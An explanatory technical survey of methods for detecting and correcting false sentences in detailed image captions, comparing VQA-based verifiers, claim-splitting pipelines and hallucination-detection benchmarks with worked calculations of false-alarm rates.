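Here i is the image, t is the text, and q(t) is the question made from t. The metric works with any VQA model whose answer probabilities are accessible, without further training.

As in VQ2, using the probability instead of the answer limits the effect of a bias towards "yes". For example, on questions generated from Winoground captions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of those whose correct answer was "no".

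In LLaVA-1.5, the image patches come before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the patches. Lin and colleagues argued that a model should be able to process an image differently depending on the question, as people do. They built CLIP-FlanT5, which uses two-way attention, with the same image encoder and the same 665,000 training examples as LLaVA-1.5. On Winoground, it matched both captions to both images in 46.0% of examples, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5. Two-way attention may explain only part of this gain, because the two also contain different language models, and CLIP-FlanT5's had already been trained on more than 400 language datasets.

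Researchers usually file VQAScore with the question-answering metrics. Gordon and colleagues, for example, list it alongside TIFA, VQ2 and Gecko. It does run a VQA model, but its procedure is almost identical to that of an entailment verifier:

| Method | Question to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yarom and colleagues' verifier | Does this image entail the description? | probability of "yes" relative to "no" |
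| VQAScore | Does this figure show the text? | probability of "yes" |
| VNLI-Critique | Does the text align with the image? | probability of "yes" relative to "no" |

Unlike TIFA, VQAScore cannot skip a claim, because its question always contains the whole text. The right answer to that question also behaves as truth does, because adding a detail can turn a "yes" into a "no" but never the reverse. (Nothing forces a model's probabilities to follow this rule.)

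VQAScore differs from an entailment verifier mainly in that its models were not trained for entailment. They were trained on general questions about images, with no special emphasis on statements that are nearly right, so they may answer "yes" when only most of a text fits the image.

Asking one question about an entire paragraph isn't much use for finding errors, though. In DOCCI-Critique, 95.1% of the sentences in Gemini-1.5-Pro's captions were correct, but only 64% of the captions, which averaged twelve sentences, had no errors. Even a perfect verifier would answer "no" for the other 36% without indicating which sentences were wrong. Asking about each sentence separately is more useful, but the verifier then needs a way to resolve references such as "it" or "the man".

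### VNLI-Critique: a verdict and a reason for each sentence

Gordon and colleagues built VNLI-Critique to check the sentences of long captions in context. It is a version of PaliGemma 2, a Google vision-language model with about 10 billion parameters. Its SigLIP encoder divides a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 patches, while the CLIP model used in CLIPScore divides an image into 49. A painted number that fills half of one CLIP patch would cover about ten SigLIP patches, so the verifier is much more likely to detect where the 16 is.

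The training examples were real captioning mistakes rather than edited captions. Gordon and colleagues trained more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2 to write captions, using different settings so that the captions would vary in style and in their errors. Human annotators then labelled every sentence and explained what was wrong with the false ones. Training used the majority label as the correct answer and the longest explanation as the target critique. All the captions came from one family of models, so VNLI-Critique's training data may include fewer of the errors typical of other captioners.

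The model was trained on two tasks. In the first, it receives the image, a sentence from the caption, and the part of the caption before that sentence, and it answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the sentence aligns with the image. The relative probability of "Yes" is the score. In the mural caption, the earlier sentences let the model work out that "its side" means the side of the painted car.

The preceding text can also mislead the verifier. If an earlier sentence wrongly calls a cat a dog, it is unclear how the verifier should judge "Its collar is red". Context that looks true might also make a false sentence seem more plausible. Gordon and colleagues report no comparison with and without the context, so it is hard to say how much it helps overall.

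In the second task, the model is told that the sentence is inaccurate and must explain why. For a caption of an anime-style picture, VNLI-Critique wrote that the light comes from the right, not the left, and that some text is at the bottom, not the top. Such a critique is more useful to an editor than a low score because it identifies what to correct.

To test the critiques, Gordon and colleagues had several models explain the errors in sentences that people had already found to be false. Human judges then decided whether each explanation was correct and relevant, and the table gives the percentage that passed. M-HalDetect is another collection of captions with sentence labels.

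| Model | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 78.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 64.9 | 79.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 44.2 | 62.6 |

VNLI-Critique was about as good as GPT-4o, which is impressive for a model whose training took an hour and a half and cost around $230 in computing. But more than a quarter of its explanations on DOCCI-Critique missed the actual error. The test also doesn't cover what happens when the verifier wrongly flags a true sentence. The model still has to name an error in response to the second prompt, so it will probably make one up.

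### From critiques to corrected captions

Gordon and colleagues used the critiques to repair captions. VNLI-Critique checks every sentence and writes a critique of each one it flags. Gemini-2.0-Flash then rewrites each flagged sentence to fix the error the critique describes. They applied this method to two collections of machine-written captions, DetailCaps-4870 and PixelProse, and had people judge a sample of the flagged sentences before and after the rewrite.

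On DetailCaps-4870, people judged 15% of the flagged sentences correct before revision and 61% correct after it. On PixelProse, the share rose from 24% to 75%. The sentences that were already correct before revision were false alarms. After revision, 39% of the flagged sentences on DetailCaps-4870 and 25% on PixelProse were still wrong.

The pipeline repaired between 54% and 72% of the flagged false sentences from DetailCaps-4870, depending on how many true sentences it made false. Of every 100 flagged sentences, 85 were false before rewriting and 61 were true afterwards. If all 15 true sentences stayed true, the pipeline repaired 46 of the 85, and if it made all 15 false, it repaired 61. The repair rate may well be nearer 72%, because a critique of a true sentence describes an error that isn't there, and a rewrite based on it will often make the sentence false.

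A rewrite can also become true by leaving something out. The caption of the anime picture described a man resting one hand on his chin and holding his jacket with the other. According to the critique, his hands are not visible, and the sentence was rewritten as "He is looking at the viewer." This correction was right, but if the critique had been mistaken, the caption would have lost two true details and the judges would still have marked the sentence correct. The judges also looked only at flagged sentences, so these results don't show how many errors the verifier missed.

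### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, and a single verdict doesn't show which one is wrong, so some verifiers split the caption into individual claims. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduced CapMAS, which corrects captions this way using existing models without extra training.

Lee and colleagues first tested ways to detect invented objects in long captions by LLaVA-NeXT. One common method flags objects that the captioner named with low probability. Another has the captioner write 40 more captions and flags objects that rarely reappear. Neither worked for objects named after about the 192nd token. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because a captioner relies more and more on its own text as the caption grows. Asking the same model "Is there a ... in the photo?" about each object, without the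 caption, worked better (the ROC-AUC was 0.81, against 0.74 for the best alternative). A model can therefore detect some of its own mistakes when asked about them without the surrounding text.

CapMAS has three steps. A language model first splits the caption into claims, so that "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes "A house has a red roof" and "A house has a chimney". A vision-language model then gets the image and one claim at a time, with the words "True or False?" in front. Each claim u gets a hallucination score

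$$H(u)=-\log\big(\max\left(p(\text{True})-p(\text{False}),\,\varepsilon\right)\big)$$

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", which would give every confident claim the same score.) Claims with a score above a threshold π count as false. Finally, a language model gets the original caption with the lists of true and false claims, and removes what is false. This last model has no access to the image.

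The threshold sets how confident the checker must be in a claim to keep it. If p(True) and p(False) add up to 1, a threshold of 1.0 keeps only claims with a p(True) of at least 0.68. The table shows the threshold's effect on captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which also served as the checker. Factuality is the percentage of claims that GPT-4o judged true, and coverage is the percentage of prepared questions about the image that a language model answered correctly from the caption.

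| Threshold π | Probability needed | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | – | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 76.8 | 40.0 |

The mildest setting removes many errors and lowers coverage only slightly. The strictest setting lowers coverage further without improving factuality, so it only removes more true details.

A checker that is weaker than the captioner also deletes true details. When LLaVA-NeXT-13B checked GPT-4V's captions, factuality rose from 77.1% to 85.3%, but coverage fell from 53.5% to 48.4%. With the stronger InternVL-Chat-V1.5 as the checker, factuality rose to 82.1% and coverage stayed at 53.5%. Asking GPT-4V to review and improve its own complete caption lowered factuality to 69.8% after three rounds. This suggests that the separate questions help, not just the additional computation.

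These factuality figures are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values. GPT-4o judged each claim using the image and a human reference caption, and it accepted only 62.8% of the claims in captions that people had carefully written for DOCCI. Lee and colleagues attribute this low figure to GPT-4o's limited image understanding. When they changed the spatial relations in the same captions, the figure fell to 51.9%, while CLIPScore barely moved, from 81.3 to 81.4.

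### DCScore: from claims to one number

Ye and colleagues designed DCScore, the GPT-4o metric that agreed best with the ratings in DeCapBench, to grade captions, where CapMAS corrects them. GPT-4o splits the caption into a set P of claims, and people split a detailed human caption of the same image into a set O. GPT-4o then finds the set Q of claims that both captions share and judges which claims in P are true. With P_true as the set of true claims, precision and recall are

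$$s_p=\frac{|P_{true}|}{|P|},\qquad s_r=\frac{|Q|+|P_{true}\setminus Q|}{|O|+|P_{true}\setminus Q|}$$

The term |P_true \ Q| is the number of true claims that the human caption lacks. Adding it to both the numerator and the denominator rewards a caption for including them.

Suppose a caption makes ten claims and eight are true. Five of those eight also appear among the twelve claims in the human caption. Precision is 8/10, or 0.80. Recall adds the other three true claims to both the numerator and the denominator, giving (5 + 3)/(12 + 3), or 0.53. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.64. DCScore averages two such means, one for all claims and one for only those that directly describe the image, so remarks about the atmosphere count less than visible facts.

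The final score again combines accuracy with coverage, so the verdicts on individual claims are better for finding errors. An error can even raise recall, because the matching prompt calls for the most similar claim and allows differences in attributes and position. For example, "the 16 is on the side" might match "the 16 is on the front". DCScore also needs a detailed human caption, which a new image won't have.

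Claim verdicts can also be used to train captioners. In the same work, Ye and colleagues used one reward for the share of claims that were true and another for the number of claims. LLaVA-1.5-7B started with a DCScore of 24.5 on their benchmark. Training with the accuracy reward alone raised the score to 25.2, training with the count reward alone lowered it to 10.0, and training with both raised it to 34.5. The benchmark checks claims in much the same way as the accuracy reward does, so these scores probably overstate the method's benefit, but the drop to 10.0 still shows the risk of rewarding detail without checking it.

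### What splitting loses

Splitting a caption into separate claims can hide errors in how its parts fit together. Suppose a caption mentions "a red car on the left", but the picture has a blue car on the left and a red one on the right. "There is a red car" and "There is a car on the left" are both true, so checking them separately misses the error. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), which uses claim splitting in one of its training methods, gives the language model an explicit rule to keep linked facts together.

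Claims, like separate sentences, can also fail to identify the person or thing they are about. The example in CapMAS's instructions splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three claims that begin with "He", which CapMAS then checks separately. DCScore gives objects labels such as "cat1" and "cat2" and puts all the claims in a single prompt, so GPT-4o can use the other claims to work out which cat is which. This restores some context but gives up some of the isolation that helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

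Lin and colleagues measured the loss on Winoground by using the same model, CLIP-FlanT5, to run VQAScore and three metrics that split the text. VQAScore got both captions and both images right in 46.0% of examples, compared with 16.0% for TIFA, 14.0% for VQ2 and 9.8% for the Davidsonian Scene Graph. Random scores would get 16.7%. For a caption in which someone talks angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, one of the generated questions was "is the someone talking on the phone?", which has the same answer for both images.

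Winoground is close to a worst case for splitting, because its captions differ only in how their parts fit together. Most sentences in a long caption are simpler, and the methods tested split texts into questions rather than statements. Still, the result is a good reason to keep a sentence whole unless it contains clearly separate facts.

### Separate verdicts and false alarms

Judging each sentence separately prevents the dilution that hides a single error in a long caption's similarity score. The false sentence gets its own score, which doesn't rise when the caption includes more true sentences. Averaging the verdicts brings the dilution back, because a caption with one false claim in forty has a precision of 0.975.

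The price is that every additional sentence is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The probability that it flags at least one sentence in a fully correct caption of ten sentences is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

The table gives this probability for captions of different lengths:

| Statements checked | 5% false alarms each | 1% false alarms each |
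|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |

Splitting sentences into single claims makes a false alarm somewhere in the caption more likely, unless claims are much easier to judge than sentences. If ten sentences become forty claims, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% per sentence to about 1.3% per claim to keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 40%. Current checkers may be far from that. GPT-4o rejected 37% of the claims in DOCCI's human-written captions, and if most of those claims were true, nearly every caption would get at least one false alarm.

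Gordon and colleagues report a 15% false positive rate for VNLI-Critique on DetailCaps-4870, but they calculate it as a share of the flagged sentences rather than of the true ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sentences are true and the verifier flags 200, including 30 true ones. Then 15% of the flags are false alarms, but the verifier has flagged only 30 of the 800 true sentences, or 3.75%. Even at that rate, it would flag at least one sentence in about 32% of correct ten-sentence captions.

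The weakest assumption in this calculation is that false alarms are independent. A verifier that mistakes a statue for a person will probably reject several true sentences about the statue, so its false alarms will be concentrated in fewer captions. Captioners' errors cluster in this way. In DOCCI-Critique, 87.6% of the sentences in Qwen2-VL's captions were correct, and the captions averaged 9.8 sentences. Independent errors would leave about 27% of the captions free of mistakes, but the actual share was 41%. If false alarms cluster similarly, a 5% false-alarm rate per sentence would affect fewer than 40% of correct ten-sentence captions, though still many more than 5%.

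How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged caption. An editor who reviews only the flagged sentences will see an average of one false alarm for every two correct ten-sentence captions, whether or not the verifier's mistakes are independent. But discarding every flagged caption from training data would remove up to 40% of the correct ten-sentence captions and only about 10% of the correct two-sentence ones. The remaining data would over-represent short captions, even if the long ones were just as accurate.

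## How the methods compare at finding false sentences

Gordon and colleagues tested similarity scores, TIFA and several verifiers on the same human-labelled sentences. On the DOCCI-Critique benchmark, which they created, CLIPScore and SigLIP similarity did no better than guessing, while their verifier, VNLI-Critique, reached an ROC-AUC of 0.93.

### The same sentences for every method

DOCCI-Critique uses 100 photographs from the DOCCI collection. Fourteen models, from the early MiniGPT-4 to GPT-4o, described each photograph, producing 1,400 captions with 10,216 sentences. The captions average 753 characters, and the sentences average 104. Five people judged every sentence with the whole caption in view, and they had to explain each error. By majority vote, 76.5% of the sentences were correct.

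Gordon and colleagues also used two existing datasets. M-HalDetect has shorter captions of photographs, all written by one captioner. CHOCOLATE has captions of charts and plots, and checking a sentence often requires reading a value off an axis. The table gives each method's ROC-AUC.

| Method | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect | CHOCOLATE (charts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
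| SigLIP similarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| TIFA | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| VQAScore with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| VNLI-Critique | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

CLIPScore's 0.48 is 0.02 below chance, which could easily be luck because all the sentences describe the same 100 photographs, so it doesn't show that false sentences reliably score higher than true ones. On M-HalDetect, SigLIP gave the true sentence the higher score in 63% of true-false pairs, so similarity scores contain a little information about truth, but not enough to pick out false sentences.

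TIFA did better than the similarity scores on photographs, but worse than expected from the earlier arithmetic. A sentence of 104 characters has about 18 words, for which TIFA would normally generate about 11 questions. If the VQA model answers 84.5% of them correctly, a correct sentence should outscore one with a single false element in about 79% of pairs. TIFA's actual ROC-AUC on DOCCI-Critique was 0.61. The difference is probably due partly to the arithmetic's simplifying assumptions and partly to captioners' mistakes being harder to check than the average TIFA question.

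Some vision-language models also failed as verifiers. InstructBLIP performed at chance, and so did PaliGemma 2 before extra training turned it into VNLI-Critique and raised its ROC-AUC on DOCCI-Critique from 0.51 to 0.93. Access to the separate image patches is therefore not enough, and the model also has to learn to judge statements that are nearly right.

VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 also gets its image features from a CLIP encoder, but it scored 0.73 where CLIPScore scored 0.48. Its encoder is probably larger than CLIPScore's, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of this size suggests that CLIP's patch features contain a good deal of information that CLIPScore's cosine similarity doesn't use.

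### Why similarity fails even on one sentence

The 77-token limit can't explain these results if the similarity models scored each sentence by itself. At 4.9 to 5.8 characters per token, a 104-character sentence has 18 to 21 tokens, far below the limits of CLIP and SigLIP and close to the 20 tokens that Zhang and colleagues estimated as CLIP's effective length. Dilution should also be much weaker, since a sentence makes only a handful of claims compared with twenty in a full caption.

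CLIPScore gives the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of FOIL's pairs, but each pair contains two versions of one caption, which are easier to rank than sentences about different things. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an error lowers the cosine by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true version of a sentence then outscores the false version about 84% of the time. Suppose also that the cosines of different sentences vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, because "a man rides a horse" matches a picture more strongly than "a small cup stands in the corner". A randomly chosen true sentence then outscores a randomly chosen false one only about 59% of the time. If the captioner's mistakes are subtler than FOIL's swapped nouns, the average drop is smaller and this percentage is closer to 50%.

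Gordon and colleagues don't report which versions of CLIP, SigLIP and TIFA they used, or whether these methods received the earlier sentences of the caption. The similarity scores could have been at a disadvantage either way, because leaving out the earlier sentences would have removed the information needed to interpret "its side", and including them would have pushed many inputs over the token limit. *AlignBench*, discussed below, helps to settle both points.

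### VNLI-Critique away from home

VNLI-Critique had an advantage on DOCCI-Critique because its training captions described other DOCCI photographs and were labelled by human annotators using the same procedure. However, those captions came from different captioners, so it had not learned the test models' particular mistakes.

The other two datasets show how much this helped. VNLI-Critique led VQAScore with GPT-4o by 0.05 on DOCCI-Critique but by only 0.01 on M-HalDetect. On charts, it trailed by 0.11 and also lost to Gemini-2.0-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That result is unsurprising because Gordon and colleagues had not trained it on charts, but a user should not expect 0.93 on unfamiliar images.

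VQAScore with GPT-4o, which involved no training on these captions, also beat CLIPScore, by 0.40, 0.26 and 0.28 on the three datasets. The case against similarity scores therefore doesn't depend on VNLI-Critique.

### Ranking captioners and setting a threshold

Gordon and colleagues also used the verifiers to rank the 14 captioners. When they ranked by the share of error-free captions, VNLI-Critique's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human one. The verdicts also show how strict each verifier was. For each captioner, the table uses the average share of sentences per caption that the judge accepted as correct.

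| Judge | Captioner with the lowest share | Captioner with the highest share | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 97% | – |
| VNLI-Critique | 48% | 95% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 53% | 99% | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 84% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 28% | 0.70 |
| InstructBLIP | 97% | 100% | 0.35 |

InstructBLIP accepted almost every sentence, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected almost every sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probabilities still separate true sentences from false ones better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.65, but its default answer puts the threshold in the wrong place. Someone who uses such a model should set the threshold using labelled sentences instead of relying on its "yes" or "no".

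VNLI-Critique and GPT-4o came close to both the human ranking and the human shares. The shares can match even when individual verdicts are wrong, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. This may have happened to some extent with GPT-4o, whose verdicts on individual sentences were less accurate than VNLI-Critique's.

### AlignBench and HalDec-Bench

Saito and colleagues built *AlignBench* from about 2,000 web and COCO images and a further set of generated pictures. The benchmark has 89,473 labelled sentences. They gave each detector one sentence and the image, without the rest of the caption. Vision-language models had to write a score from 0 to 100 for how correct the sentence was.

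SigLIP's average ROC-AUC was 0.53, and the retrained TripletCLIP got 0.51. GPT-5 was the best detector, at 0.81. The sentences averaged 18 words and each model received only one at a time, so truncation can't explain SigLIP's result. Missing context can't explain the gap between SigLIP and GPT-5 either, because GPT-5 also saw each sentence alone. The SigLIP model had only 0.2 billion parameters, and a larger version might do somewhat better.

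Saito and colleagues also tested whether context helps by comparing two detectors' ROC-AUC with and without all the sentences before the one to be judged, on captions by three captioners. GPT-5-mini's ROC-AUC changed by +0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. Llama-4's hardly changed on two captioners and fell by 0.04 on the third, partly because it more often failed to return a score in the right format. Perhaps most sentences are clear without context, or perhaps the added text causes errors as often as it prevents them. Context could still matter for the minority of sentences that begin with "it" or "he", but an average over all sentences would hardly show the effect.

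*HalDec-Bench* (Saito and colleagues, 2026) extends *AlignBench* with captions by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and pictures from newer image generators. The sentence counts for the six original captioners are identical in the two benchmarks, and around 86% of *HalDec-Bench*'s 104,000 sentences were already in *AlignBench*. The two benchmarks therefore count as one line of evidence, independent of DOCCI-Critique. The table shows the ROC-AUC for captions by four of the captioners and the average over eight captioners.

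| Detector | LLaVA-NeXT captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

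GPT-4o's average of 0.66 is far below the 0.88 that VQAScore got from the same model on DOCCI-Critique. The gap may come mainly from how the scores are obtained. Harder data is probably not the main reason, since Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 0.73 on DOCCI-Critique and 0.70 on *AlignBench*, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.65 and 0.63. VQAScore uses the probability of "yes", which can separate a fairly safe sentence from a slightly doubtful one. A model that writes out a score tends to repeat the same few numbers, and every tie between a true and a false sentence counts as only half a win.

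The benchmarks treat unverifiable sentences differently, which may also affect the scores. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) generally counts such sentences as errors, as DOCCI-Critique does. Under the paper's annotation guidelines, calling an ordinary tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, but naming Paris is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

Verifiers score much higher on older benchmarks. GPT-5-mini had an ROC-AUC of 0.95 on FOIL, 0.92 on SugarCrepe and 0.91 on Winoground, but 0.70 on sentences by GPT-4o. Vision-language models have thus largely solved the word-order problem that CLIP failed on, but the mistakes that good captioners still make are harder to detect.

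### Errors that verifiers miss

No detector did well on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. The highest ROC-AUC was 0.62, from Qwen3, which was at chance on GPT-5's captions. The Gemini captions contain only about 190 false sentences, so each result is uncertain by roughly ±0.04 and the ranking of the detectors is unreliable.

Wrong labels could also lower these scores. When Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences, they found 97% of the labels correct, which implies about 30 wrong labels per 1,000 sentences. In Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the annotators marked 76 of every 1,000 sentences as false. In the worst case, all 30 wrong labels would be among those 76. A perfect detector would then give low scores to the 46 sentences that are really false, but would score the other 30 like any other true sentence. Its ROC-AUC would be (46 + 15)/76, or about 0.80. Even then, wrong labels would explain only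 about half of the gap between 0.62 and a perfect score. Wrong labels may be more common for careful captioners, though, because annotators agreed least about GPT-4o's sentences.

A better explanation is that stronger captioners get the easy things right, so their remaining errors are in details that other models also find hard to see. In *HalDec-Bench*, captioners that did better on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, tended to make errors that GPT-5-mini was worse at detecting.

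Detectors are also worse at checking their own captions. The 109-billion-parameter version of Llama-4 had an ROC-AUC of 0.60 on its own sentences, while a weaker detector, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, got 0.66 on them. GPT-4o gave its own false sentences higher scores than Llama-4's false sentences. In Gordon and colleagues' data, LLaVA-OneVision accepted nearly 100% of the sentences written by what appears to be the same model and ranked that captioner first of 14, while people accepted 82% and ranked it seventh. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since only Gemini 3 Pro did better on GPT-5's captions. Gemini 3 Pro's low score on its own captions is hard to interpret because every other detector also did poorly on them.

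Saito and colleagues call this self-preference. It can occur even when a model doesn't favor its own style, because a model that mistook a statue for a person while writing the caption will probably make the same mistake when checking it. Whatever the cause, a checker from a different model family is safer.

The opening sentence of a caption tends to get a high score whether or not it is true. The detectors in this test had no information about a sentence's position, so the cause must lie in the sentence itself. Opening sentences are usually general summaries, such as "The image shows a busy street", and Saito and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many such sentences. The practical effect is limited because opening sentences contain the fewest errors, but a mistake about the main subject of a picture is one of the worst a caption can make.

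False sentences can also sound more likely than true ones. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, so that the picture gave no help, Llama-4's language model assigned a higher probability to the false sentences on average. This fits the idea that captioners fill gaps with what usually appears in such scenes, as with the checkered flag in the mural. A detector that relied on plausibility would therefore be wrong more often than not. Llama-4 still detected false sentences well for several captioners, so it must have used the image too.

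Detectors gave higher scores to false sentences about direction and number than to those with any other type of error. To tell which way a bird faces, the model has to make out the bird's head. Counting has been a weakness since CLIP, and current models still miscount objects.

Extra computation helps somewhat. The smaller Llama-4 had an ROC-AUC of 0.68 on GPT-4o's sentences when it wrote the score first. Asking it to explain its reasoning before the score raised this to 0.71, and averaging the scores from ten such answers raised it to 0.75. Averaging the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini also beat the better of the two models for most captioners, but the averaged score reached only 0.58 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

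### Finding the wrong words

An editor needs to know which words are wrong, and identifying them is much harder for current models. In one of Saito and colleagues' tests, the models were told that a sentence was false and only had to mark the incorrect part. Only 24% of the passages marked by the best model, Llama-4, overlapped enough with the ones people had marked.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on complete captions in *DetailVerifyBench*. They had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images, 200 each of screenshots, natural scenes, charts, film frames and posters. The captions average over 200 words. Annotators corrected the errors and kept the rest of the text, so the edits show which words were wrong. They found 1,724 incorrect passages, or fewer than two per caption on average. Natural scenes, which were photographs from DOCCI, had the lowest share of captions with errors, at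 26%, compared with 90% for posters.

Each model had to copy the caption and put tags around the wrong words. Wang and colleagues scored the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged).

A second version of the benchmark adds errors to the corrected captions. One language model inserted plausible errors, and another looked for them without seeing the image. Errors the second model found were too easy, so they were removed and the first model tried again. After two rounds, finding most of the remaining errors should require the image.

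| Model | F1 on real errors | F1 on inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The gap between the columns is surprising, since the inserted errors were carefully made to be difficult. It is another reason to be cautious about results on constructed errors, although the models ranked similarly in both versions (a Spearman correlation of 0.86).

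Part of the gap may come from the scoring. About 37% of the real captions contain no errors, and these captions seem to count as zero in the published figures. For example, Seed 2.0 Pro found at least 14% of the wrong words in every category but one, yet its overall recall is only 12%. If error-free captions do count as zero, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.63 on the real errors, and Qwen3.5's 0.13 would correspond to about 0.21 on the captions that contain errors, which is still poor.

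Misread text was the easiest kind of error to locate, and Gemini 3 Pro found 40% of these errors. Errors in spatial relations were the most common, but most models found less than 15% of them. The caption for one Mac screenshot mentions the Safari icon in the row of apps at the bottom of the screen. The icon is usually there but was not in this screenshot, and most models missed the error. This is the same kind of mistake as the checkered flag.

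Researchers were still working on this task in late 2026. *HalluWord* (2026) is a benchmark for finding the wrong words in a model's own output. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a shared task in which several teams built hallucination detectors for vision-language models.

The results for video are no better. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators accepted or corrected captions that six recent models wrote for 196 short clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro also listed defects for most of the captions, but the number it listed separated accepted from rejected captions with an ROC-AUC of only 0.56. The comparison put Gemini at some disadvantage because its count included defects in a separate timeline, while the annotators judged only the summary paragraph. Annotators could also reject a summary for leaving out something important,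 so the test measured more than factual accuracy.

Annotators recorded more errors when they judged less text at once. They recorded errors about camera movement in 2.7% of captions when they read the summary, and in 12.8% when they went through the timeline piece by piece. Khedia and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the timeline's separate field for camera work, which made the models say more about it. But annotators also recorded every other type of content error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often in the timeline. People probably overlook errors when they judge a whole paragraph at once, so human labels for long texts may understate how many there are.

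### When errors are rare

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how many sentences are false, but the usefulness of a detector does. According to the labels in *HalDec-Bench*, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences are false. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false sentences and 20% of true ones. In 1,000 sentences, 65 are false and 935 are true, so the detector correctly flags 52 sentences and wrongly flags 187. The share of flags that are right is

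$$\frac{0.8 \times 65}{0.8 \times 65 + 0.2 \times 935} = \frac{52}{239} \approx 0.22$$

Nearly four flags in five are false alarms. The same detector would look much better on a weaker captioner:

| Captioner | False sentences per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 266 | 213 | 147 | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 191 | 153 | 162 | 49% |
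| GPT-4o | 82 | 66 | 184 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 52 | 187 | 22% |

Real detectors would lose more than this from top to bottom, because better captioners also make errors that are harder to detect. If the scores of true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of false sentences and wrongly flags 20% of true ones has an ROC-AUC of about 0.88. The best detector of GPT-5's errors, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.76. On the same assumption, it would catch 69% of the false sentences and wrongly flag 31% of the true ones, and only about 13% of the sentences it flagged would be false.

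The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 5.6% for half the flags to be right while the detector still catches 80% of GPT-5's false sentences. Requiring two detectors to agree is one way to lower it. If two detectors with the original rates made mistakes independently, both would flag 64% of the false sentences and 4% of the true ones, so 53% of the joint flags would be right. But models tend to make mistakes on the same details, so the real gain would be smaller.

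Rare errors are less of a problem for someone who wants clean training data and doesn't mind discarding correct sentences. In the first example, 761 of the 1,000 sentences have no flag, and 13 of these (1.7%) are false. Saito and colleagues tried a stricter version with the smaller Llama-4, keeping only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that it scored highest. The share of false sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%, although the detector's ROC-AUC on these captions was only 0.68. Data cleaned this way also seems more useful for training. A CLIP model fine-tuned on about a million captions selected by a verifier put the right COCO image among its top five results for 58.6% of captions, compared with 56.3% after training on randomly selected captions.
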